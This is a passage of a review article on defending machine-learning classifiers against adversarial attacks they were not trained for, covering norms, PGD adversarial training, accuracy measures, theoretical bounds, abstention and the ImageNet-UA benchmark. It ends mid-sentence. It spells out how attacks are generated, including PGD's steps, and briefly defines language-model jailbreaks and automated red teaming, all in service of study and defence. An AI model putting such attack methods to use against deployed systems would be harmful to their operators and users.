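# Defending machine learning models against unforeseen attacks: what has been achieved since 2021

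## What the 2021 list asked for and how to judge it

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning model give a wrong answer. The best-known kind targets image classifiers, which are programs that sort pictures into categories. An attacker takes a photograph that the classifier labels correctly and changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and the classifier then puts the picture in a different category. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described this effect in neural networks in 2013. Adversarial examples matter for security because similar models detect malicious software, intruders and pirated video, and the people these models are meant to catch have good reason to search for such inputs.

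Most defenses researchers built over the following years dealt almost only with small pixel changes. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues asked the field to also address attacks a person could plainly see and attacks whose form the defender does not know in advance. To judge how far researchers have met that request, we need to know what the usual defense does and which attacks it fails to stop.

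### Threat models and norms

Every defense assumes a threat model, which is the set of changes an attacker can make to an input. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) orders threat models by how much freedom the attacker has. In the most restrictive, the attacker is given a random input and may change it only in ways that no person could detect. Less restrictive ones allow any change that preserves the content, any input that looks unsuspicious, or any input that carries a required payload. The least restrictive allows any input at all. Gilmer and colleagues complained that defense papers mostly studied tightly restricted changes without naming a real attacker who would have to obey the restriction.

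The restriction is usually a limit on the change's norm, which is a measure of its size. An image can be treated as a list of numbers, to which the attacker adds a second list, δ. The L-infinity norm of δ is the largest change to any single number. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L1 norm is the sum of the changes with their signs ignored. A norm-bounded attack may use any δ whose norm is at most some limit ε.

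These norms permit quite different changes. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255. On that scale, *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) sets limits equivalent to 4 for L-infinity and 2,000 for L1, and each limit permits changes that the other forbids. An L-infinity attacker can shift every number by 4, for a total of 12,288, about six times what the L1 limit allows. An L1 attacker can shift seven numbers by 255 each, while the L-infinity limit allows only 4.

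Norms also don't cover everything an attacker might do to a picture. An attack type is a family of attacks that change inputs in the same way, such as warping, recoloring or adding noise. Spatial attacks, such as the widely used StAdv and Elastic, move pixels slightly instead of changing their values. A small shift can be hard to see and still produce a large L2 norm. This is one reason some researchers prefer a perceptual distance, usually LPIPS, which is a learned estimate of how different two images look to a person.

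### Adversarial training

The standard defense is adversarial training: the developer generates attacked inputs while the model is learning and trains it to answer them correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

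Here θ is the model's weights, x is an input, y is its correct label, S is the set of changes the threat model allows, and L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. In the inner part, the attacker looks for the allowed change that increases the loss most, and in the outer part, the developer chooses weights that keep the loss small even under that change.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) performs the inner search. Mądry and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.

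1. Start from a random point within the limit around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives for each number the direction that makes the model's answer worse.
3. Move every number by 2 in that direction.
4. Clip the result, so that any number more than 8 away from its original value returns to exactly 8 away. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken seven steps.
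6. Update the model's weights on the finished image, paired with its correct label.

Steps 1 to 5 are the attack, and step 6 is the outer update. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) describes how the best step direction and the projection both change for other norms. The projection then moves the input to the nearest allowed point. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimization, justifies updating the weights on the worst input alone, provided the search finds it. PGD finds only an approximation, so the theorem does not strictly apply, but the method works well in practice.

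Training this way also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues' network classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 95.2% after ordinary training. Under a stronger attack of 20 steps, it still classified 45.8% correctly. That is a large gain, since an ordinary model in Tramèr and Boneh's experiments fell from 95.7% to zero under an L-infinity limit half as large.

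Mądry and colleagues called PGD a "universal" adversary among attacks that rely on gradients, meaning that other gradient-based methods were unlikely to search the set of allowed changes much better. The claim did not cover changes outside that set, and they named broader notions of similarity between images as a direction for future work. Maini and colleagues similarly described adversarial training as robust in practice, at least against the kind of change used in training.

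Even inside the set, a defense can look stronger than it is. A fair test needs an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defense. Anish Athalye and colleagues showed why in 2018. Shortly after reviewing ended for that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, they broke many of the submitted defenses.

### The request

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* covers four areas of research, and the request comes from section 2.2, on adversarial robustness. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that research at the time mostly studied norm-bounded attacks, and they encouraged broader definitions. They suggested that researchers could consider attacks that are perceptible or "whose specifications are not known beforehand".

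They gave two examples of attacks that an imperceptibility limit doesn't describe. Malware doesn't need to closely resemble a harmless program; it succeeds if the detector misses it. Someone who wants to get a protected image past a copyright detector can rotate it or distort it in a new way. Gilmer and colleagues had already worked through a similar case, the illegal restreaming of a pay-per-view boxing match. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, and viewers tolerate this because they want to see the fight. Such attacks were common by 2018.

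On defense, Hendrycks and colleagues listed several assumptions that researchers had explored too little. For example, a self-driving car has several cameras, and an attacker may struggle to fool them all consistently. More important for later work, they noted that existing defenses were typically static and suggested that future ones could change at test time, while the system is in use, to counter attackers who adapt.

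The section is mild in tone. It concedes that "research on simplified problems helps drive progress" and warns only against leaning too heavily on any one simplification. Work on norm-bounded attacks could therefore still serve the request if the resulting protection carries over to other attacks. The section also doesn't specify how much robustness would be enough. A 2022 follow-up that Hendrycks co-wrote comes closer to a standard. It describes an ideal system that decides reliably when adversaries with large budgets use unexpected, novel attacks, and that also detects when it is being attacked. It would be unreasonable to expect a field to reach that ideal in five years, but by that standard a better score on the usual L-infinity test would not answer the request.

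### How much the defender knows

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) defined an unforeseen attack as one that the designer of the defense does not know and that does not change how a person would label the input. Its everyday example was advertisers altering the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads.

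The word needs care, because a defender is seldom either fully informed or fully ignorant. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, compared the set of attacks that can occur in use with the set that the defender can draw on in training, which gives three cases:

- All attacks known. The two sets are the same. Training one model against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks and then testing it on those three belongs here.
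- Some known. The sets overlap. An attacker may use any change that does not alter how a person would classify the picture, while the defender can write down only part of that range, such as the norm-bounded part.
- None known. The sets have nothing in common, as when a defender prepares for imperceptible changes and the attacker pastes a conspicuous patch onto the image.

Dai and colleagues placed unforeseen attacks in the middle case, which they thought the most realistic for images because anyone who invents a new attack can still use the old ones. That seems right, so defending against attacks that are all known in advance is useful but does not meet the 2021 request. Resisting a slightly stronger version of a familiar attack does not meet it either, because the type of attack is the same.

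No one can test a defense against an attack that nobody has thought of, so researchers test it against held-out attacks, which are known attack types that they keep out of training. This substitute is reasonable but imperfect, because a designer who has read about a held-out attack can favor methods that resist it, even without training on it. The attacks that researchers find easy to program may also differ from those a determined opponent would choose.

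### Average and union accuracy

Results against several types of attack can be summarized by average accuracy or union accuracy. Average accuracy is the mean of a model's accuracies under each type of attack. Union accuracy is the share of inputs that the model gets right under every attack in the set, which is equivalent to letting the attacker choose the most effective attack for each input. Union accuracy can never exceed accuracy under the most damaging attack, and it is often lower because different attacks defeat the model on different inputs.

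The two measures can rank the same models in opposite orders. Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 models against L-infinity noise, against small rotations and shifts of the image, or against both, and tested them on 1,000 images.

| Attacks used in training | Average accuracy (%) | Union accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity only | 40.0 | 8.7 |
| Rotations and shifts only | 41.3 | 0.0 |
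| Both, worst one for each image | 72.4 | 65.7 |
| Both, all of them for each image | 73.0 | 65.2 |

The model trained on rotations and shifts has a slightly higher average accuracy than the model trained on L-infinity noise. But it scores roughly 83% on rotations and zero on noise, so an attacker who can choose between them will choose noise and always succeed. The L-infinity model still classifies 8.7% of the images correctly whichever attack is used. Tramèr and Boneh preferred the union measure for security, and they were surely right for cases where the attacker can choose. The average is still useful when every model's union accuracy is near zero, because only the average can then show whether a model has improved. It is also a fair summary where attackers can't choose.

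A model's accuracy can fall below its union accuracy, though, when an attacker combines attacks. When Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker combine a weaker rotation with weaker noise, the accuracy of the model with 65.7% union accuracy fell to 56.0%. The model had been trained against rotation and noise separately, but not against the two combined.

### From images to language models

Image classifiers were the main test case when the list appeared, partly because, as Hendrycks explained in the 2022 follow-up, gradient-based attacks on images were already very strong, whereas attacks on text were weaker and often could not use gradients. In *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, Hendrycks (2023) recommended studying attacks on large language models as well as unforeseen attacks on images.

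A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give an answer its developers trained it to refuse. The input does not have to stay close to any original text, so a small norm bound poorly describes what the attacker can do.

Automated red teaming uses a program or another model to search for inputs that make a system fail. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attack's goal, so a lower rate is better for the defender.

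### Four questions

Four questions determine whether the field has done what the list asked, and a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the next.

1. Can researchers measure the problem? They need attack types that the defense has not trained on, at a range of strengths, which is what benchmarks such as ImageNet-UA and MultiRobustBench try to supply. They also need attacks that search well. One of Tramèr and Boneh's models, trained on handwritten digits, seemed to withstand L1 and L2 attacks that followed gradients, but its accuracy was only 52% once they added attacks that did without them.

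2. Do defenses generalize on average? The evidence here is average accuracy over held-out attacks, compared with a model that had ordinary training and with one trained on a single norm. Accuracy on unaltered inputs belongs beside it, since a defense that ruins normal performance is one that few people will install.

3. Do they generalize in the worst case? This calls for union accuracy or, failing that, accuracy on the most damaging held-out attack. For a language model the equivalent is whether any method in the test succeeds, because an attacker needs only one that does.

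4. Can defenders update them in time? Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argued that no single model was likely to withstand every future attack, and that a defense should therefore come with a quick way to repair it. They would accept higher error when a new attack first appears, provided that the model recovers within a short, stated period, still resists the old attacks and stays accurate on ordinary inputs. Retraining after an attack, which researchers study under the name of continual robust training, is slower than the test-time change that the 2021 list had in mind, but it answers the same worry about static defenses. How long a repair may take depends on how much damage an attacker can do while waiting for it.

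## Theory: when protection against one attack carries over to another

Adversarial training may also protect a model against attacks that were not used in training. This depends on which features of the input the model relies on, because different attacks damage different features. Theorists have proved that for some pairs of attacks, no model can be robust to both. They have also proved limits on how much harm a new attack can add, and stronger guarantees for defenders who can learn from the attacker or decline to answer.

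### Gaps between norms

Researchers usually rescale the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, common limits on an attack's changes are 8/255 (about 0.03) for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) trained models with each limit. Under the L-infinity limit, the changed picture can be anywhere in a cube centered on the original, while under the L2 limit it can be anywhere in a ball.

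At a corner of the cube, every number has changed by the full 8/255. The L2 norm of that change is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is three and a half times the L2 limit of 0.5. An L2 attacker can change a single number by 0.5, about sixteen times the L-infinity limit. The cube and the ball overlap. An attacker can change up to 254 of the 3,072 numbers, about 8% of the picture, by the full 8/255 and stay within both limits.

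A defender can't cover both with one larger L-infinity limit. The smallest cube that contains the whole ball has a limit of 0.5, and every pixel value is within 0.5 of mid-gray. An attacker with that limit can therefore turn every picture into the same gray square, and no classifier can then tell the pictures apart.

### Strong and weak features

A model that resists one of these attacks may rely on the features that the other destroys. A made-up example with two linear classifiers illustrates this. A linear classifier multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the class from the sign of the total. Suppose that inputs of the positive class have one strong feature with a value of 1 and 10,000 weak features that average 0.05, while inputs of the negative class have the same values with minus signs.

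Classifier A uses only the strong feature, with a weight of 1, so a typical positive input scores 1. Classifier B uses only the weak features, with a weight of 0.01 each, so the same input scores 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5. The attack succeeds if it pushes the score below zero.

An L-infinity attacker with a limit of 0.1 can lower every feature by 0.1, which lowers A's score by only 0.1 but B's by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10. An L2 attacker does best by changing features in proportion to their weights, which lowers the score by the limit times the L2 norm of the weights. That norm is 1 for both classifiers, so an L2 attacker with a limit of 2 can lower either score by 2.

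| Classifier | Score before attack | Loss under L-infinity attack of 0.1 | Loss under L2 attack of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (one strong feature) | 1 | 0.1 | 2 |
| B (10,000 weak features) | 5 | 10 | 2 |

Classifier A survives only the L-infinity attack, and classifier B survives only the L2 attack. A third classifier that combines them by adding the strong feature, with weight c, to B's score can't survive both attacks, because it survives the L-infinity attack only when c is above about 5.6 and the L2 attack only when c is below about 4.8.

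Tramèr and Boneh proved that on data of this kind no classifier of any design escapes the conflict. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0 \ge 1/2\\ -y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1)$$

Each weak feature is therefore mostly noise, shifted slightly, by η, toward the correct label. According to the theorem, any classifier's error, averaged over an L-infinity attack with a limit of 2η and an L1 attack with a limit of 2, is at least one half. A classifier that always gives the same answer achieves this error.

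The proof is short. The L-infinity attacker shifts every weak feature by 2η, so that the weak features look like those of the opposite class while the strong feature stays as it was. The L1 attacker flips the strong feature and leaves the weak ones alone. A positive input under the L-infinity attack now has a strong feature typical of the positive class and weak features typical of the negative class. So does a negative input under the L1 attack. The classifier can't tell the two apart, yet they need different answers. Let p be the probability that it answers "positive" to this mixture, and q the probability that it answers "positive" to the reverse mixture. Then

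$$\text{accuracy}_{\infty} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+p-q), \qquad \text{accuracy}_{1} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+q-p),$$

and the two accuracies always add up to 1. Every point a defender gains against one attack costs a point against the other. The result also covers the L2 attack in the made-up example, because a change with an L1 norm of 2 never has an L2 norm above 2.

Tramèr and Boneh found nearly the same conflict between L-infinity noise and small rotations or shifts. If the features form a grid, a shift can move the strong feature to any of N positions, hiding it among the weak ones. The average error is then at least 1/2 minus a term of order 1/√N. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 49.

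The conflict between attacks is much milder on real images than in the theorem. Tramèr and Boneh cautioned that their data model was far simpler than real data, and their experiments support this. They trained one CIFAR-10 model against L-infinity noise and another against L1 noise, and the models reached 71.0% and 66.2% accuracy under the attacks they had trained on. Without any conflict, a single model could have a union accuracy of 66.2%. The best model they trained on both attacks reached 61.1%, about five points lower. For L-infinity noise together with rotations and shifts on handwritten digits, the best model reached 83.8% against a possible 91.4%. The theorem proves that a conflict can be unavoidable, but only experiments can show how large it is for a given pair of attacks and a given dataset.

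The same theory helps explain when attackers gain by blending two attacks, using a fraction of each attack's limit. Against a linear classifier, the damage from a blend of L-infinity and L1 noise is a weighted average of the damage from each, so it can't exceed the larger one. This bound doesn't hold for a blend of noise and rotation. Results on the CIFAR-10 models roughly matched the theory. Blending the two kinds of noise lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%, a much smaller drop than from blending noise and rotation.

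### Models that ignore real changes

Training against ever larger changes has a different problem, because a large enough change alters what the picture shows. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studied invariance adversarial examples, which reverse the usual failure because the model keeps its answer when a person would change theirs. For instance, changing 20 pixels could turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, and overly robust models still labeled it a 3.

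The cause is that norms don't match human judgment. A change with an L2 norm of 19 can replace the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, while random noise of the same norm is imperceptible. For a given picture, let ε* be the norm of the smallest change that makes it show another class. Some larger changes don't change the class, and a model trained with a limit below ε* may still fail on them. Training with a limit above ε* teaches the model to give the original label to some pictures that now show something else.

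A better measure of distance would reduce the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that eliminating it is as hard as perfect classification. A distance with no mismatch would place every picture closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another, so anyone who had it could classify a new picture perfectly by finding the nearest labeled one. Perceptual distances such as LPIPS may therefore improve on norms, but they are unlikely to identify every harmless change correctly.

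The researchers measured the effect on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits and at that time the only image dataset on which models withstood large norm-bounded changes. For each of 100 test images, a program searched for the closest training image of a different digit, after small rotations and shifts, and changed the original toward it as far as an L-infinity limit allowed. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people then labeled a mix of original and altered digits. At a limit of 0.4, at least 70% of the labelers agreed on a different digit from the original for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones.

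One of the models tested came with a mathematical proof that it would keep the correct label on at least 87% of test images under any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. The proof was valid, but it assumed that such changes never alter the correct label. The model agreed with the human labelers on 63% of the program's images and only 12% of the handmade ones.

Defended models did worse than undefended ones on this test. On the program's images that had changed people's answers at a limit of 0.4, an undefended model gave the same answer as people for 51%, and a defended model called Binary-ABS did so for 8%. This side effect also extended further beyond the training limit than the protection did. Adversarial training with a limit of 0.3 gives an MNIST model very little protection at 0.4, yet models trained with a limit of 0.2 did worse than an undefended model on invariance examples at 0.3 and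 above.

Such models can still score well on ordinary test images because the dataset is too uniform. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that an MNIST digit is an 8, even after large changes to the image, but it doesn't define an 8. When Tramèr and colleagues added rotated and shifted digits to the training data, models agreed with people more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended model.

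For color photographs, this matters mainly at larger limits. The usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 is small, and Tramèr and colleagues cited work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled human labelers. A defender can raise the limit somewhat, but can't prepare for unknown attacks by raising it indefinitely.

### Limits on the harm from a new attack

The results so far concern particular pairs of attacks, whereas Dai and colleagues looked for a property of the network that limits how much worse a new attack can be. Let S be the set of changes the defender trains against and T the set the attacker can use. Dai and colleagues count an attacker as unforeseen only if T contains every change in S and some others. This definition covers an attacker who adds L-infinity noise to the L2 attacks, but not one who switches from L2 to L-infinity noise.

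They treated the network as a feature extractor h, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, followed by a final classifier. The variation of h over T is

$$V(h,T)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2 .$$

For each picture, this takes the two allowed versions whose features differ most, and then averages that difference over all pictures. If L_S and L_T are the model's expected losses under the worst change in each set, then

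$$L_T-L_S\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T).$$

Here σ limits how quickly the final classifier's output can change as the features change, and ρ limits how quickly the loss can change with that output. Because T is assumed to be a superset of S, it allows both the worst version of a picture under S and the worst version under T. The features of these two versions can't differ by more than the maximum in the definition, and ρ and σ convert that limit into a limit on the difference in loss.

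A defender cannot compute V(h,T) without knowing T. Dai and colleagues therefore used an expansion function, s, which links variation under the unknown attack to variation under the known one. The function must satisfy V(h,T) ≤ s(V(h,S)) for every feature extractor the defender might end up with, increase with its input, and fall to zero as its input does. Where such a function exists, reducing variation under the known attack also lowers the upper bound on the harm from the unknown one. Dai and colleagues built a training method on this idea.

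An expansion function doesn't always exist. If S contains only the unaltered picture, as in ordinary training, the variation over S is zero for every network and so can't limit the variation over T. For linear feature extractors, Dai and colleagues proved that an expansion function exists when S is a norm-bounded attack and T also includes attacks bounded by another norm, provided that the extractor doesn't stretch some directions far more than others. The function is then a straight line through zero.

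The slope of that line matters as much as whether the line exists. For a single linear score on a CIFAR-10 picture, adding an L2 attack of 0.5 to an L-infinity attack of 8/255 can multiply the score's variation by up to 15.9. This worst case occurs when the score depends on only one number in the picture. Going from the L2 attack alone to both attacks can multiply the variation by up to 3.5, which occurs when the score weighs all the numbers equally. These are the same ratios that separated the cube from the ball. By the same reasoning, an expansion function exists for the attacks on classifiers A and B, even though neither classifier's protection carries over.

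Whether an expansion function exists for neural networks is an open question. Dai and colleagues trained 15 networks on CIFAR-10 for each of two source attacks and measured variation at 315 points during training. In all four pairs of source and target attacks they examined, a line with a fairly small slope lay above every measurement. This is encouraging, but the networks were all trained in similar ways on one dataset, and the theorem requires the relation to hold for every network in the class.

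Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, removed the superset assumption. Their bound compares any two attacks, with sets of allowed changes C₁ and C₂, through the logits, which are the raw scores a network gives each class before it converts them into probabilities. If h(x) now stands for the logits and attack 1 is the more damaging, then with probability at least 1 − ρ over a sample of n pictures,

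$$L_1-L_2\;\le\;\frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_{x'\in C_1(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2+\max_{x'\in C_2(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2\Big)+M_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}} .$$

M₁ limits how quickly the loss changes with the logits, M₂ is the largest possible loss, and ρ is now just the chance that the bound fails. The final term accounts for having only a sample and is small, about 0.014 with 10,000 pictures, a maximum loss of 1 and 95% confidence. The bound no longer needs one set to contain the other because it measures both attacks from the unaltered picture. The same quantity also limits the gap between the loss on unaltered pictures and the loss when the attacker can use whichever attack raises the loss more.

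This theorem is more general, but one of the two distances in its sum is for the new attack, and the theorem has no counterpart to the expansion function for estimating that distance in advance. An attacker can always leave a picture unaltered, so the loss under the milder attack is never below the ordinary loss. The distance for the more damaging attack is therefore enough on its own to bound the gap. If the new attack is the more damaging one, the defender has not measured the distance required for this bound. Reducing the measured distance may well reduce the other, but this has to be tested by experiment.

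Both results are upper bounds, so a low value is reassuring, but a high value doesn't mean the model will fail. Dai and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that their bound can be quite loose and may predict the loss under an unforeseen attack poorly. A small gap also isn't enough to make a model useful, since a network that gives every picture the same output has no variation and no gap. The bounds require a loss that changes gradually, whereas accuracy jumps when a picture crosses from one class to another, so a small gap in loss doesn't necessarily mean a small gap in accuracy. Neither theorem helps predict which attacks will come. A defender can use the theorems to choose between training methods, but not to certify a model against unforeseen attacks.

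### Learning from the attacker

Stronger guarantees are possible if the defender has some access to the attacker. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) assumed nothing about the set of allowed changes but gave the defender a perfect attack oracle. This procedure takes a classifier and a labeled example, and either returns an allowed change that defeats the classifier or confirms that none exists. Their simplest algorithm relies on an online learner, which sees examples one at a time and updates its rule after each mistake.

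1. Start with the online learner's initial rule.
2. Ask the oracle to attack the current rule on each training example in turn.
3. Whenever an attack succeeds, give the altered input and its correct label to the online learner, which updates the rule.
4. Repeat until the oracle fails on every training example in one complete pass.

The process ends because a good online learner makes only a limited number of mistakes. This limit is the Littlestone dimension of the class of rules the learner chooses from, defined as the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best learner when some rule in the class is always right. The number of training examples the algorithm needs grows in proportion to this dimension. Montasser and colleagues gave a second algorithm that usually needs far fewer examples but may have to call the oracle exponentially more often.

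They also considered a defender who has no oracle and faces a real attacker after deployment. If the defender sees every successful attack, learns the correct label and updates the model, the number of successful attacks is at most the Littlestone dimension, whatever the attacker does. Of these theorems, this one comes closest to the 2021 request, because the attacks can be entirely new. It also supports the idea that a defense should change while it is in use.

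However, the conditions are demanding, since some rule in the class must resist the attacker perfectly and the defender must notice every successful attack. The limit on successful attacks can also be large or infinite. For rules that compare one number with a cutoff, and a million possible cutoffs, it is about 20, because each mistake can halve the remaining options. With a continuous range of cutoffs there is no limit, even though this is one of the simplest classifiers. Montasser and colleagues proved that the limit for such rules must depend on the dimension, because an attacker can force a number of successes proportional to it, even against a learner that knows the exact distribution of unaltered inputs.

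A perfect oracle is also unrealistic, since practical attacks such as PGD sometimes miss changes that would fool the model. If the attacker is imperfect and doesn't adapt, the defender can still train a model that rarely fails against it, but the guarantee doesn't extend to a stronger attacker. Montasser and colleagues left open the question of when a model can withstand a test-time attacker that differs from the one it trained with, which is the original problem of unforeseen attacks.

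### Declining to answer

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gave the attacker even more freedom. Test inputs can be anything and need not resemble the training data. No classifier that always answers can defend against this attacker, who can find a single mistake and submit it repeatedly. The defender may therefore abstain, and it sees a whole batch of unlabeled test inputs before deciding which ones to answer.

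The Rejectron algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier h. It then searches for another rule that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many test inputs. The algorithm abstains where the two disagree, because the training data can't be used to tell which is right. It repeats the search until no such rule disagrees with h on more than a small share ε of the test batch.

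This works because the true rule is itself one of the candidates. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the inputs it still answers, the true rule would disagree with it on all of those, and the search would not have stopped. Rejectron also never abstains on a training example, so it should rarely abstain on new inputs from the same source. With n training examples and n test inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, both the share of wrong answers and the share of unaltered inputs on which it abstains are at most

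$$\varepsilon^{*}=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

Here d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination. It measures how flexible the class of rules is. For d = 10 and n = 100,000, the formula gives about 6%. With the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, the result exceeds 100% once d passes about 1,500, and so guarantees nothing. Modern image networks have a far larger d.

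Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, for some classes of rules, no algorithm can make the sum of these two rates shrink faster than √(d/n), so halving it takes about four times as much data. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) obtained a faster rate for a different measure (OOD, or out-of-distribution, means unlike the training data). This measure adds a fixed penalty for each abstention and compares the total with that of an ideal defender who knows which inputs the attacker altered and abstains on exactly those. The excess over the ideal defender's total shrinks roughly like d/n, which gives about 0.4% for the same d and n.

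Goldwasser and colleagues ran a small experiment on handwritten letters in which an attacker found one misclassified image for each of eight letters and submitted 3,000 nearly identical copies of each image. SelectiveNet, a leading method that decides when to abstain without looking at the test batch, failed on the copies. A simplified method related to Rejectron trained a second model to distinguish training images from test images and rejected those that clearly belonged to the test set. At a suitable threshold, it made few errors and rejected few ordinary letters.

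The guarantee does not limit how often the system abstains on altered inputs. An attacker who alters every input may therefore cause it to abstain on all of them, which is acceptable for a filter that passes suspicious images to human reviewers but not for a self-driving car. The method also needs a batch of inputs, but many systems must respond to each input as it arrives. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested that a service could still run the check once a day and review what it had already let through.

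## Benchmarks that test image classifiers on attacks they were not trained for

The theorems don't predict how well a particular classifier will withstand a particular new attack, so researchers have to test it. Most published robustness figures come from a narrower test. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under attacks bounded by a single norm at a single limit, generally the norm used in the model's training.

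Within that narrow range, the standard test, AutoAttack, is as hard as its designers could make it. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the pictures the model still classified correctly after the previous ones. A better attack might succeed on a picture where these fail, so measured accuracy is only an upper limit on the true figure. Almost every model had lower accuracy under AutoAttack than its developers had reported.

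Models that rank high on this leaderboard may still be vulnerable to attacks under other norms. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten leading L-infinity models from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard as it stood in March 2026 and found an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points across norms. Ten models is a small sample, and attacks under other norms are the ones most similar to the training attack. Two other benchmarks, ImageNet-UA and MultiRobustBench, include less similar attacks that warp, recolor or cover the picture.

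### The first ImageNet-UA

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, larger and more varied than CIFAR-10. For the first version of their benchmark, in 2019, Kang and colleagues used 100 of these classes and eight attacks. Four were already known: L1, L2, L-infinity and Elastic. They wrote the other four themselves:

- JPEG alters the numbers in which the JPEG format stores a compressed picture, then converts the result back to pixels.
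- Fog draws a bank of fog over the picture.
- Snow covers small areas with snowflakes.
- Gabor overlays a texture of short wavy stripes.

In each case, a program adjusts the distortion to mislead the model. This adjustment matters more than the amount of distortion. For example, light snow placed by the program exposed more errors than heavy snow placed at random.

Attacks differ in difficulty, so an accuracy of 40% could be excellent against one and poor against another. Kang and colleagues therefore compared each model with models that had trained on the test attack itself. Let Acc(A, ε, M) be the accuracy of model M under attack A at strength ε, and ATA(A, ε) the best accuracy they achieved by training against A. The model's score on that attack, over six strengths, is

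$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)} .$$

A score of 100 means the model does as well as models trained on the attack. The overall score, mUAR, is the mean over six attacks: L1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor. It leaves out L-infinity and L2 because defenders usually train on those.

Kang and colleagues trained 48 models against the eight attacks at various limits. The table gives some of their results, with limits on the 0-to-255 scale.

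| Training attack and limit | Accuracy on unaltered pictures (%) | L-infinity score | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Adversarial training helps against attacks it didn't include, since even the weakest of these defended models has more than twice the mUAR of the undefended one. But raising the limit from 8 to 32 cut mUAR from 42.2 to 31.8, even as it lifted the L-infinity score from 82.6 to 88.1. A researcher who tested only with L-infinity noise would have concluded that the model had improved. Accuracy on unaltered pictures also fell, but only by about a ninth, while mUAR fell by a quarter. Kang and colleagues concluded that the models were fitting L-infinity noise too closely.

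Training on L2 noise worked better and raised scores on Elastic, Gabor and Snow as well as on the other norms, but not on Fog. Training on L2 and L-infinity together took twice the computing power and raised the best mUAR only from 50.7 to 50.9. This was still far below the study's best score on each individual attack, which was always above 80 and usually came from a model trained on that attack.

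### The 2023 version

In 2023 Kang and colleagues, with Maximilian Kaufmann as the new first author, rebuilt the benchmark around 19 attacks, 18 of them new. The core test uses eight: JPEG, Elastic, Snow, Gabor, Wood (which overlays wood grain), Glitch (which shifts color channels within horizontal bars), Kaleidoscope (which adds colored polygons) and Pixel (which makes the picture blocky). The other eleven are for fuller evaluation and for tuning defenses, so designers can experiment without using the core eight.

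All 19 attacks have the same form. Each is a function A that takes a picture x and a list of hidden variables δ and returns an altered picture:

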